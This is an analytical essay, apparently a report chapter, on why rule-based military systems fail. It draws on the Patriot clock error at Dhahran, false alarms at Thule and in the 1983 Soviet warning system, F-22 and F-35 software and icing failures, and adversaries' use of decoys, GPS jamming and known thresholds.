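Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, reports that the software engineer Martyn Thomas asked on a system safety mailing list why the computer was using time since start-up at all. He suggested that the program could instead have used GPS time or the time since the start of the current radar scan, which would never have grown large enough to cause trouble.

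Ladkin concluded that there were two separate design faults. The software represented time inaccurately, and it measured time since start-up instead of a short time from a recent event. He asked whether the miscalculation would still have happened without each fault, and found that correcting either one would have prevented it. Causal analysis therefore can't show which fault was more important, and Ladkin leaves that question to the standards of software engineering. He describes the interceptor as misaimed, whereas GAO says the battery never engaged the Scud, but his argument about time doesn't depend on this.

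He also pointed out that GAO says nobody expected the Patriot to run for so long, but doesn't say whether the system's written requirements set a limit. If they did, the crew was using the system outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which it was designed and tested. If they required continuous operation, the program failed to meet them. If they didn't address running time, the designers relied on an unwritten assumption about how crews would behave. GAO's description fits the last possibility best but doesn't rule out the others.

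#### The warning and the repair

The Army's Patriot Project Office learned of the problem from the Israeli data on 11 February 1991, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it didn't specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they assumed no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

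Officials had the data to calculate that a 20 per cent shift in eight hours would become 50 per cent in 20 hours, but GAO found that they never did so. They could have corrected the shift by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started on about 21 February, the day the message went out.

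The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* reported in 1991, from Army documents obtained by the Associated Press, that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but that nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to get from its port of entry to Dhahran. The article also says that technicians sent no alert to crews because they considered the problem minor. This is harder to reconcile with the message of 21 February, unless a vague note about a coming software change doesn't count as an alert. In either version, nobody had told the crew how many hours was too long to run the system.

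The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Army investigators therefore said, according to the newspaper, that they would never know for sure exactly why the system failed, but that the software fault was the most likely reason. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The fault very probably stopped the battery from trying, but a correct program might not have saved the 28 soldiers.

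### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of accidents like this in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted in 1979.

As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. An emergency cooling system started, but someone had left one of its valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

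Perrow argued that two properties together make such accidents unavoidable. The first is complexity, by which he meant that parts affect each other through connections that designers did not foresee and operators can't see. The second is tight coupling, which means that a fault in one part reaches the next too fast for anyone to step in. People have time to work out what is going on in a complex system if it has slack, and they can understand and prepare for faults in a tightly coupled system if it is simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have accidents sooner or later, however careful people are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

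Even a very small risk of an accident adds up over many uses. If each use of a system carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63 per cent after a million uses and over 99 per cent after five million. This is as true of a bicycle brake as of a complex system. Perrow argues that in complex systems, nobody can calculate the chance of an accident in advance, because the dangerous interactions are the ones nobody has anticipated, and adding safeguards creates new interactions.

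#### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers, known as high-reliability theorists, studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with fewer accidents than one might expect, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They concluded that good organisation can make even very hazardous work extremely safe. UNIDIR reproduces a comparison of the two schools from political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. High-reliability theorists recommend making safety the top priority, duplicating important parts, letting people on the spot respond to surprises, and constantly training and learning from mistakes. Perrow's side replies that safety always competes with other goals, that people conceal or misreport errors, and that nobody can train for an unimagined event. They add that a complex system needs people on the spot to make decisions,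 whereas a tightly coupled one needs central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

The disagreement about duplication, or redundancy, is the easiest to put into numbers. If one computer fails once in 1,000 missions and a backup fails equally often and independently, they fail together once in a million missions. High-reliability theorists call this making a reliable system out of unreliable parts. But if a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 10,000 missions, a hundred times as often. UNIDIR adds that extra parts can interact unexpectedly and make the system harder to understand, and that people who know they have a backup may take more risks.

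Both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists could cite Dhahran as evidence. Inside the computer, the coupling was tight, because a misplaced gate made the battery lose the Scud within moments and left the crew no time to find out why. If Skeel is right, the fault also came from an improvement that interacted with older code, much as Perrow would expect. But the Army had two weeks between the Israeli data and the attack. It knew about the fault, the repair existed, and a restart would have taken a minute and a half. An organisation with the habits that high-reliability theorists describe would have told every crew to restart at least every few hours, which would have removed this particular error. The case is therefore good evidence that complex software produces surprises, but it only weakly supports the claim that the resulting accidents are inevitable.

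The general dispute is hard to settle because neither theory predicts how many accidents will occur in a given period. Perrow's supporters can attribute a long safe record to luck that will run out, and their opponents can blame any accident on poor management. In a passage that Scharre quotes, Perrow wrote that trying harder to reduce failures would help a great deal but would not be enough for some systems, and that people would have to live with the risk of those systems, shut them down or redesign them radically.

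UNIDIR doubts that the high-reliability methods carry over to weapons that operate largely without people, since most of the methods concern what people notice and do. This doubt seems justified for a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, but less so for a battery with a crew, a radio and an off switch. Whether the methods help such a crew depends in practice on how much time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm, and whether anyone can act in that time.

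### One flaw in every copy

Every unit with the same version of software has the same errors, because installing software means copying it exactly. Eight F-22s, for example, all had computer failures when they crossed the International Date Line. Mechanical defects, by contrast, vary from one unit to the next. One launcher may have a cracked bolt while the others are sound, and guns wear out at different rates.

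Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, because people in the same situation reach different conclusions. Autonomous weapons of the same type could all fail together, so armed forces that consider using them should estimate the total damage if they did.

The expected number of failures can be the same whether failures are independent or share a cause. Suppose that an army has 60 batteries and that each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given night. The expected number of failures is 0.6 in either case. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 60 batteries fail on the same night is 10^−120, which is effectively zero. If a single flaw causes all the failures and the same event triggers it everywhere, all 60 fail together on one night in 100, on average, and none fail on the other nights. Placing batteries so that they cover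 for each other therefore gives good protection against independent failures but none against a shared flaw.

The copies can fail at different times, however, because a flaw causes a failure only when something triggers it. The Patriot's clock error depended on when each crew had last restarted its computer. A battery that had been running for four hours would have had a shift of only about 10 per cent, even with the same program as Alpha Battery. Staggered restarts would have kept some batteries accurate at any given time. But such differences between units give no protection when the trigger is a date, a position on the map or a signal that every unit receives.

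Identical copies of software also have an advantage. Once someone finds a flaw in one unit, they know that every unit has it, and a single repair works for the whole fleet. The Israeli recordings revealed a fault that was also in Patriots the Israelis had never seen. By contrast, when mechanics find a cracked bolt in one launcher, they have to inspect all the others.

Designers can reduce the risk by having two teams write separate programs for the same task, so that one team's coding error is less likely to appear in the other's program. This costs far more and does little to prevent errors caused by a wrong requirement. If the specification given to both teams sets a two-second wait for a friendly reply, both programs will mislabel a friendly aircraft whose reply takes three seconds.

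### Recent evidence from the F-35

The repair that caused trouble in the Patriot affected about half a dozen places in a program. The F-35's developers have to make many changes at once to a much larger program. Nearly the whole fleet carries a set of computers called Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2), while newly built aircraft carry TR-3, which has more processing power and memory. Each set needs its own software.

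The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing, in which ordinary crews use a system under conditions meant to resemble combat. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of its March 2026 annual report, compares how many versions developers planned for each TR-2 upgrade with how many they needed.

| Upgrade | Versions planned | Versions needed | All planned capabilities delivered? |
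|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | No |

The developers had planned to release 30R08 in March 2023. In February 2024, the operational testers stopped work on it, citing stability problems, missing capabilities and deficiencies, as DOT&E reported that year. They resumed limited testing in October 2024 and began full operational tests only in September 2025.

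In fiscal year 2025, the testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the developers had done too little integration testing, which checks whether parts work together, and too little regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change to see if anything has broken.

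Some of these deficiencies probably came from interactions of the kind Skeel described, in which a change in one place upsets something elsewhere. But DOT&E doesn't give the cause of each deficiency, and a programmer can also break a working function by editing it badly. The 17 reports are consistent with the estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 errors, because testers report only the symptoms they notice. One symptom can have several causes, and many errors never produce a symptom in testing.

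The TR-3 software is in some ways more surprising, because its first task was to reproduce on new computers what the aircraft could already do on the old ones. To make it stable enough for delivery, the developers switched off some combat functions that TR-2 aircraft already had. By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 aircraft with TR-3, and DOT&E reported that none of those delivered to the US services was capable of combat. It described the latest TR-3 version, 40R02, as unsuitable for full operational testing.

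GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) attributes TR-3's three-year delay to hardware as well as software problems, and also mentions the supply chain. TR-3 was the main reason all 110 aircraft the manufacturer delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Block 4, the wider modernisation programme that depends on TR-3, is over $6 billion above its original estimate. The Pentagon now plans to finish a reduced version of Block 4 in 2031, at least five years late.

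Figures on the fleet's readiness are even harder to connect to software. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 per cent in 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. But the long-standing problems it lists include a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, so the decline can't be used to measure software errors.

The poor test results don't mean that the aircraft in service can't fight, because the fleet flies with older, released versions. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) describes F-35s on missions over Iran at the time of the test report. That article applies the phrase "predominately unusable" to TR-3, but DOT&E used it to describe the TR-2 upgrade 30R08 and its use in further operational tests. DOT&E also noted that the most recent version it had received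 for testing was more stable.

Software problems in flight are less well understood because they aren't properly recorded. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in the air, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. The fleet's maintenance-tracking system can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing. The official reliability figures therefore overstate the software's stability. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording in each annual report since the one for 2022.

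## How changed surroundings break the assumptions behind the rules

A rule can act only on what a sensor measures. The people who write it usually care about something that no sensor measures directly, such as whether a missile is on its way or whether an aircraft has landed, so they choose a measurable sign that normally goes with that fact. In the invented air-defence rule, the lack of a valid reply is a sign that an aircraft is hostile. Such a rule fails when a change in the surroundings produces the sign without the fact, or the fact without the sign.

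Suppose 40 aircraft approach the invented battery without giving a valid reply in its first month, and 38 of them are hostile. Treating a missing reply as a sign of a hostile aircraft is right 95 per cent of the time. Then an allied squadron with different IFF codes moves to a nearby airfield. In the next month, the same 40 aircraft approach, plus 60 friendly ones that can't give a valid reply, so the sign is right only 38 per cent of the time. Nobody has changed the program, and the equipment detects missing replies as accurately as before.

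Rule-based systems can often improve reliability in predictable settings but often do poorly in new situations, because they can only follow the rules they have (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). At Dhahran, the change was in how long crews ran the Patriot. In the four cases below, the system's rules did not handle something in its physical surroundings.

### The moon over Thule

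On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, signalled a massive Soviet nuclear attack to NORAD, the command that watched for attacks on North America. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9 per cent. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar reported dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its highest alert level. Officials later found that the moon had been rising over Norway. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, also attributes the report to "echoes from the moon".

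The sign was a strong radar echo from above the horizon, and the assumed fact was that a missile had returned it. The moon is about 384,400 km away, much too far to be a missile, but a simple radar can get this distance badly wrong. It works out distance from the time between a pulse and its echo, and it normally assumes that each echo belongs to the latest pulse. Suppose that a radar sends 30 pulses a second. Light travels 10,000 km between pulses, so the radar can correctly measure distances up to 5,000 km, out and back. An echo from the moon takes 2.56 seconds to return, by which time the radar has sent another 76 pulses:

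apparent distance = 384,400 − 76 × 5,000 = 4,400 km

The moon then appears to be at a plausible distance for a missile. The pulse rate here is invented, so the calculation illustrates how such a mistake can happen but doesn't reconstruct what the Thule computers did.

The figure of 99.9 per cent is harder to understand, because there was no attack. A program can calculate confidence only by comparing the explanations its designers gave it. If those were missiles and random noise, and noise would produce such strong echoes once in 1,000 times, the program could rule out noise with 99.9 per cent confidence. But it would still have no evidence that the echoes came from missiles rather than something missing from its list. The Thule figure may have been calculated differently, but any calculation that left out the moon would have had the same weakness.

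It is less clear how NORAD's officers decided not to believe the warning. The alarm is covered in an originally Top Secret history of American warning systems by the Institute for Defense Analyses (1975), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. According to an often repeated story, one officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. If the story is true, the officers caught the error using information that radar could not have supplied.

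### Sunlight in the Soviet warning system

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), went on combat duty in 1982. Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System* gives their maximum altitude as about 39,700 km. From there they looked at the American missile fields along the edge of the Earth, because their sensors could detect a burning missile motor against the blackness of space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellite therefore had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from a missile at the end of its burn. Each satellite was in a suitable position for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four.

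The Soviet early-warning system treated a bright infrared source at the edge of the Earth as a sign of a burning missile motor. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, it reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reflected sunlight into the sensors of one satellite, Cosmos 1382. The designers had expected reflected sunlight and chose a low viewing angle partly because light from the ground would then pass through more of the atmosphere, which absorbs infrared. But high clouds sit above much of the atmosphere. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could also line up so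 that the clouds acted like mirrors. The viewing angle that was supposed to weaken the sunlight then made it far stronger. Each new "launch" was another cloud starting to reflect sunlight into the sensors.

Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, and the time of the alarm is a problem for it. The alarm came just after midnight in Moscow, which was about two in the afternoon in Montana, allowing for summer time in both countries. The sun there was roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. A level, mirror-like cloud would have reflected the light upwards at the same angle, well above a satellite at less than 12 degrees. Tilted ice crystals, or clouds somewhere else, could still have produced the reflection. Podvig also blames reflected sunlight, which he says the software could not handle properly, but he is one of the three people who proposed the cloud explanation. Sunlight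 probably caused the alarm, though its exact path is uncertain.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning, according to a study of the incident by Chatham House, a British research institute. Ground radars showed nothing, all the missiles seemed to come from one base, and five was a strangely small number for a first strike. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he thought the system was technically unable to reach that level in those conditions. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

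Chatham House also says readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. This is surprising if the cause was a narrow reflection that only a well-placed satellite could see. The accounts differ on how far the warning went. Podvig says the system "almost generated" a serious false alarm, while Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically.

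Petrov's judgement was good, but the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far. Several command centres stood between him and the Soviet leadership. Chatham House reports that Soviet forces are believed to have planned to launch under attack, which in practice meant waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A confirmed warning could still have led to a preliminary command preparing the missiles for launch, which would have been dangerous in a tense year.

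### Eight fighters at the date line

The F-22 failure of 2007 is the least well documented of the four. Horowitz and colleagues rely on the same television remarks as Scharre, but add that the aircraft lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. The retired general who made the remarks said that the pilots couldn't reset their systems and that their tanker aircraft led them back to Hawaii.

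The general blamed a few lines of code but did not say what they did. One possibility is that they mishandled longitude, which computers often store as a number from −180 to +180. Over most of the open Pacific, the date line follows the meridian where the two ends of this scale meet. A jet flying west is at −179.9 degrees shortly before the line and +179.9 degrees shortly after it. At the equator, these points are about 22 km apart, but a program that subtracts one number from the other gets 359.8 degrees, or about 40,000 km.

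In that case, the software would have treated a large difference between two longitudes as a sign that two places were far apart, which is true almost everywhere on Earth. A navigation program could reject the sudden jump in longitude as impossible and stop giving a position, and a fuel program that needs the distance to the destination could then stop too. This would explain why several systems failed together, but a fault in handling the change of date could also have caused those failures.

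### The F-35A lost at Eielson

On 28 January 2025, an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after its computers switched to the controls meant for an aircraft on the ground. The pilot ejected and suffered minor injuries. In a report published in August 2025, the US Air Force's accident investigation board traced the switch to ice in the landing gear.

Each leg of the landing gear contains a strut, a shock absorber that the aircraft's weight compresses on the ground and that extends again after take-off. When the "weight-on-wheels" sensors detect that a strut isn't fully extended, the computers assume the aircraft is standing on its wheels. This matters because the computers must respond differently to the pilot's controls on a runway than in the air.

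The temperature was about −18 °C. After take-off, the nose gear did not retract properly, and when the pilot lowered it again, the wheel was stuck at an angle of about 17 degrees to the left. He circled for about 50 minutes while he and people at the base discussed the problem by telephone and radio with five engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. They decided he should try to straighten the wheel with a "touch-and-go", briefly touching the runway and taking off again.

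After the first attempt failed, the pilot tried again. Touching the runway compressed the main struts, and this time ice inside them stopped them from extending fully once the aircraft was back in the air. The sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, which was enough to switch the computers to ground mode even without a software malfunction, and the pilot could no longer control the aircraft.

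In the board's account, the direct cause was hydraulic fluid containing water, which froze in the struts and led to the false indication. Investigators found that about a third of the fluid in the nose gear and the right main gear was water, though it should have contained none. The board listed separately the factors that had substantially contributed:

- the decisions of the people involved, including those on the conference call,
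- poor oversight of the base's hazardous materials programme, which covered the hydraulic fluid, and
- failure to follow the procedures for servicing the hydraulics.

A Lockheed Martin maintenance newsletter had warned in April 2024 that these sensors could give wrong readings in extreme cold and make the aircraft hard to control. The board thought that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have advised a full landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. As at Dhahran, there was a warning, but it played no part in the decision. Nine days after the crash, another F-35 at Eielson had a similar icing problem and landed safely.

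### Missing conditions and new combinations

At Thule and probably at the date line, the rules did not cover an event that was certain to happen. The moon rises nearly every day, and any aircraft crossing the Pacific reaches the meridian where longitude changes sign. American engineers had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946. The knowledge was available, but apparently nobody had written it into the program.

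The 1983 alarm and the Eielson crash were different because each came from a combination of conditions, many of which people had already considered separately. Soviet designers knew about reflected sunlight and chose a viewing angle to reduce it. The F-35's manufacturer knew that the aircraft's sensors could be wrong in extreme cold, and pilots routinely practise touch-and-go landings.

Combinations are much harder to check than single conditions because there are so many of them. Suppose engineers list 20 conditions that may be present or absent, such as cold, water in the hydraulic fluid, a jammed nose wheel and a repeated landing. These form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations in total. Most are harmless, and engineers can dismiss many by reasoning about how the parts work. But the Eielson crash needed at least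 the four conditions named above, so a review of every pair would not have examined that combination.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. An engineer can find a missing condition by taking the system to new places and asking people who work there what happens. To find a dangerous combination without going through a million cases, she has to work backwards from the rule and ask which conditions can produce the sign it relies on. For example, she could start with "strut not fully extended" and list everything that might stop a strut from extending fully, including ice.

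### Change between activation and attack

A weapon's surroundings can change between its activation and its attack, even if the commander checked them carefully beforehand. The target may leave, other people may arrive, or the weather may alter what the sensors detect. The longer the weapon operates without a new check, the less the commander can rely on the earlier one.

Suppose that a drone operator sees an enemy vehicle and launches a weapon to search for it, and that the vehicle can travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h) in any direction. After 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, it can be 27 km away. It could therefore be anywhere in a circle with this area:

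A = π × 27² ≈ 2,290 km²

The possible distance grows in proportion to time, but the area grows with the square of time:

| Time since the last sighting | Greatest distance | Possible area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.8 km | 10 km² |
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 254 km² |
| 30 minutes | 27 km | 2,290 km² |
| 60 minutes | 54 km | 9,160 km² |

Rivers, hills and the road network would make the real area smaller, and a vehicle that is hiding may not move at all. But a weapon can't easily search fast enough to make up for a delay. One that flies at 50 m/s and scans a strip 2 km wide covers 0.1 km² a second. After 30 minutes, the circle is growing by about 2.5 km² a second, about 25 times as fast as the weapon can search it.

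A larger area also contains more objects that may show the sign without the fact. Suppose that there is one civilian vehicle for every 2 km², and that the weapon's rule mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for the target. A search of the area possible after two minutes would cover about five vehicles, with a 0.5 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The area possible after 30 minutes would contain about 1,145. If the weapon examined them all, and its mistakes were independent, the chance would be:

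1 − 0.999^1145 ≈ 0.68

The rule is equally accurate in both searches, but the risk rises because the weapon applies it to far more vehicles in places nobody has checked.

#### A fixed gun and a mobile weapon

A fixed defensive gun avoids much of this problem. For example, a gun that protects a base from rockets and can hit objects up to 2 km away covers a circle of about 12.6 km², and its crew knows what normally flies there. The crew can learn when helicopters land, mark sectors where the gun must not fire, and switch it off if something unusual happens. A small, fast object heading for the base is also a fairly good sign of a rocket, since few harmless objects there behave this way.

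A mobile weapon that searches 2,290 km² may pass over farms, towns and roads that its designers and operators have never seen. A sign that identifies targets well in one valley may be unreliable in the next, where farmers use vehicles similar to the targets. A commander could reduce this variation by limiting the weapon to a small area, a short time or a target that can't move. Even then, some things may change. A bridge will be in the same place after 30 minutes, but a bus may have driven onto it.

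A weapon's surroundings can change even when it stays in one place. If a crew leaves a rocket-defence gun in automatic mode for a month, a new helicopter route may open or a neighbouring unit may start flying small drones. The risk grows with the time since the last useful check of the surroundings, even if the gun needs only a few seconds to detect and hit a rocket. A crew on site can check every few minutes. Once a weapon loses its radio link, nobody can check again, so the risk keeps growing until the weapon attacks or stops searching.

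### Would more rules solve the problem?

Engineers often add a rule for each condition that has caused trouble, and this can work. After 1983, according to Forden and colleagues, engineers changed the warning system's hardware and software to filter out rare reflections, and by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena to guide later designs. A system whose engineers have corrected it for many conditions should be safer in those conditions than a new one.

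But an added rule relies on signs too, and these can also separate from the facts. Here are possible additions for the four cases, all of them invented:

| Case | Added rule | Problem it could create |
|---|---|---|
| Thule | Ignore echoes from the direction of the moon | The radar misses missiles in that part of the sky, and a wrong clock puts the blind spot in the wrong place |
| Oko satellites | Ignore bright sources when sunlight could reflect off clouds | The satellite misses real launches at predictable times |
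| F-22 | Treat −180 and +180 degrees as the same longitude | Programs that exchange positions may disagree if only some of them use the new rule |
| F-35A | Switch to ground mode only if airspeed is also low | A faulty airspeed reading keeps the aircraft in flight mode on the runway |

The F-22 addition is simply a correction, and engineers should make it everywhere. Skeel's account of the Patriot shows what can happen if they miss a few places. The other additions exchange one kind of error for another, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. For the F-35A, losing control in the air is probably worse than a delayed switch to ground mode on the runway, so the added condition looks sensible. Engineers would still have to test it with every function that depends on ground mode.

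Extra requirements can also make a system miss real threats. Suppose sensor errors and unusual conditions cause a real attack to fail any one requirement 2 per cent of the time. If a rule has ten such requirements and they fail independently, all ten hold in only 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, of real attacks, so the rule misses about 18 per cent. Designers can make some requirements optional, but then they again have to count the combinations and decide which are good enough.

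Judgement like Petrov's is hard to turn into a rule. Chatham House notes that programmers could include the number of missiles in a warning algorithm, but that they cannot foresee every outcome. A rule that ignored warnings of fewer than ten missiles would have prevented the 1983 alarm. With a few more bright clouds, however, the system might have reported twelve missiles, and the rule would have let the warning through. The same rule would have ignored a real launch of five. Petrov considered the number together with the radars that had detected nothing, the single launch base and what he knew about the computer's faults.

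Some of the best repairs give the system a different kind of evidence, not just another rule for interpreting the same evidence. From 1984, the Soviet Union placed early-warning satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator. Forden and colleagues explain that this let the system see the American missile fields from two very different directions, at least one of which would be free of reflections at any moment. A second satellite next to Cosmos 1382 would have been much less useful because the same sunlight could have reached both.

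The sensors on the Eielson aircraft had this weakness. They were on more than one leg of the landing gear, but they all depended on the struts extending, and ice could affect every strut. The computers could also use airspeed, which doesn't depend on the struts, but the same cold weather could also block an airspeed sensor, as ice did on Air France Flight 447.

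## How an opponent makes a rule-based system misbehave

An enemy wants a weapon to fail, and can look for a condition that the weapon's rules handle badly and then create it on purpose. No one was trying to cause the failures of the radar at Thule or the F-35 at Eielson. Scharre sees an enemy's intent to cause failure as the crucial difference between military systems and equally complex civilian ones such as nuclear plants, where everyone involved is trying to keep the system safe.

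An opponent can make a rule-based system misbehave in three main ways, which differ in what he changes. In the notation introduced earlier, the fixed functions F and G turn the system's state and latest input into its next state and its action.

| Route | What the opponent changes | Example with the invented battery |
|---|---|---|
| False or missing inputs | The input, so that it no longer matches the real world | He drowns out a friendly jet's IFF reply, and the battery labels the jet "no valid reply" |
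| Exploiting a known rule | Only his own behaviour, which the sensors measure correctly | His aircraft approach at 280 m/s, below the 300 m/s threshold |
| Intrusion | F, G or the stored state | He changes the threshold to 900 m/s, and the battery ignores nearly every aircraft |

Each route needs its own defence. Securing the battery's software does not stop a pilot who flies more slowly, and an intruder who can rewrite the rule can defeat it however well it is designed. An opponent can also combine routes. For example, a spy could copy the rule from a supplier's computer without changing anything in the battery, and pilots could then fly below the threshold.

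### Decoys in Kosovo

A decoy is an object that looks like a target to a sensor. If an army has 10 tanks and puts out 30 dummies that an attacker can't tell from real ones, only a quarter of the attacker's strikes will be on tanks.

During NATO's 78-day air campaign in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges and hid much of their real equipment. How well this worked is disputed, partly because counts of destroyed vehicles differ widely. In June 1999, the Pentagon estimated that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. In September, after a team visited the strike sites, NATO announced 93 successful strikes on tanks. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators had found only 14 destroyed tanks.

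The decoys clearly drew some strikes, but neither these figures nor the difference between 93 and 14 shows how many. Where investigators found no wrecked tank, the strike may have hit a decoy, it may have missed, or the Yugoslav army may have already towed the wreck away. NATO's higher figure relied on pilots' reports and other evidence as well as wrecks.

People, including pilots, also chose most of the targets, so Kosovo is only indirect evidence about fixed rules. A pilot may become suspicious of a tank that hasn't moved for a week. A rule-based weapon will account for this only if somebody wrote it into the rule and it has a record of the past week.

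### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

Jamming drowns out the signals a system needs, while spoofing feeds it false signals that it accepts as real. Both can affect weapons that steer by GPS. The satellites are about 20,200 km up, and the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. Watt for watt, a jammer 20 km from a shell therefore reaches it far more strongly than a satellite does:

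(20,200 / 20)² ≈ 1,020,000

Good antennas and coded signals can make up part of this difference. If the shell still loses the signal, it can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but their errors accumulate. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × b × t² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², an invented value, the error is 2 m after 20 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The shell follows its rules correctly whenever it loses the signal, but it will probably miss if this happens early and may still hit if it happens just before impact.

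The best-documented example is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell. In 2023, Kyiv Post estimated that it could reach 50 km and land within 4 m of its target. A New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2024) described two confidential Ukrainian studies of Excalibur and of the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), a rocket-launched guided bomb. Both weapons worked well at first but became less effective as Russian forces adapted. Two artillery commanders said that the Ukrainian military had stopped using them.

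Published figures agree on how low Excalibur's hit rate fell but not on how quickly. The Sun Journal reprinted a Washington Post report on the Ukrainian assessments. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) carries another account, the March 2024 statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

| Account | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Time between them |
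|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian data, in Kyiv Post | 55% in January 2023 | 6% in August 2023 | About seven months |
| Ukrainian assessments, in the Sun Journal | Not given | Under 10% | "A period of months" |
| Patt, in Isegoria | 70% at first use | 6% | Six weeks |

The data in Kyiv Post cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, or about 330 a month. With that many, chance would rarely move a true rate of 6 per cent by more than about three percentage points in a month, so it can't explain the fall. However, the records for the later months were incomplete and may have left out some hits. Patt's six weeks don't fit the monthly data, which make a decline over several months more likely, though he may have been describing one part of the front or an earlier period.

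Gunners need three shells for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit when the hit rate is 55 per cent, and 38 when it is 6 per cent. These figures assume that each shell's chance of hitting is independent of the others. Jamming affects every shell in the area, so the real number could be higher.

Other satellite-guided weapons may have had similar trouble. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents that suggest Russian jamming may have affected the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The documents are weaker evidence than the Excalibur data because they don't give hit rates from before and after the jamming.

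#### Countermeasures

Ukrainian forces attacked fixed Russian radars and jammers, especially in Crimea, and could then hit targets there again. In May 2024, the US Air Force announced a contract for seekers that would let guided bombs home in on GPS jammers. Jamming would then reveal the jammer's position, but the enemy could respond with cheap dummy jammers.

Engineers also changed the weapons. Reuters reported in March 2025 that a modified GLSDB was about to return to Ukraine after 19 test firings. The tests were encouraging, but 19 firings are too few to establish a combat hit rate, especially against an opponent who will adapt again.

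A longer-term remedy is a receiver for a military GPS signal that is harder to jam. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the second generation of this equipment used up a five-year rapid prototyping period and then moved to another development track. In July 2026, more than three years after Excalibur's hit rate began to fall, the programme was still working towards operational capability.

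### Using a rule against its owner

A pilot who stays below the 300 m/s threshold defeats the invented battery without sending it any false information. Given the speed errors assumed earlier, he would fly at 280 m/s rather than 299, because at 280 the chance that any of ten readings exceeds the threshold is only about 0.03 per cent.

This delays him by only 10 seconds, since he covers the last 40 km in 143 seconds instead of the 133 he would need at 300 m/s. The radar measures his speed correctly and the software makes the right comparison, so no check of the equipment would find anything wrong.

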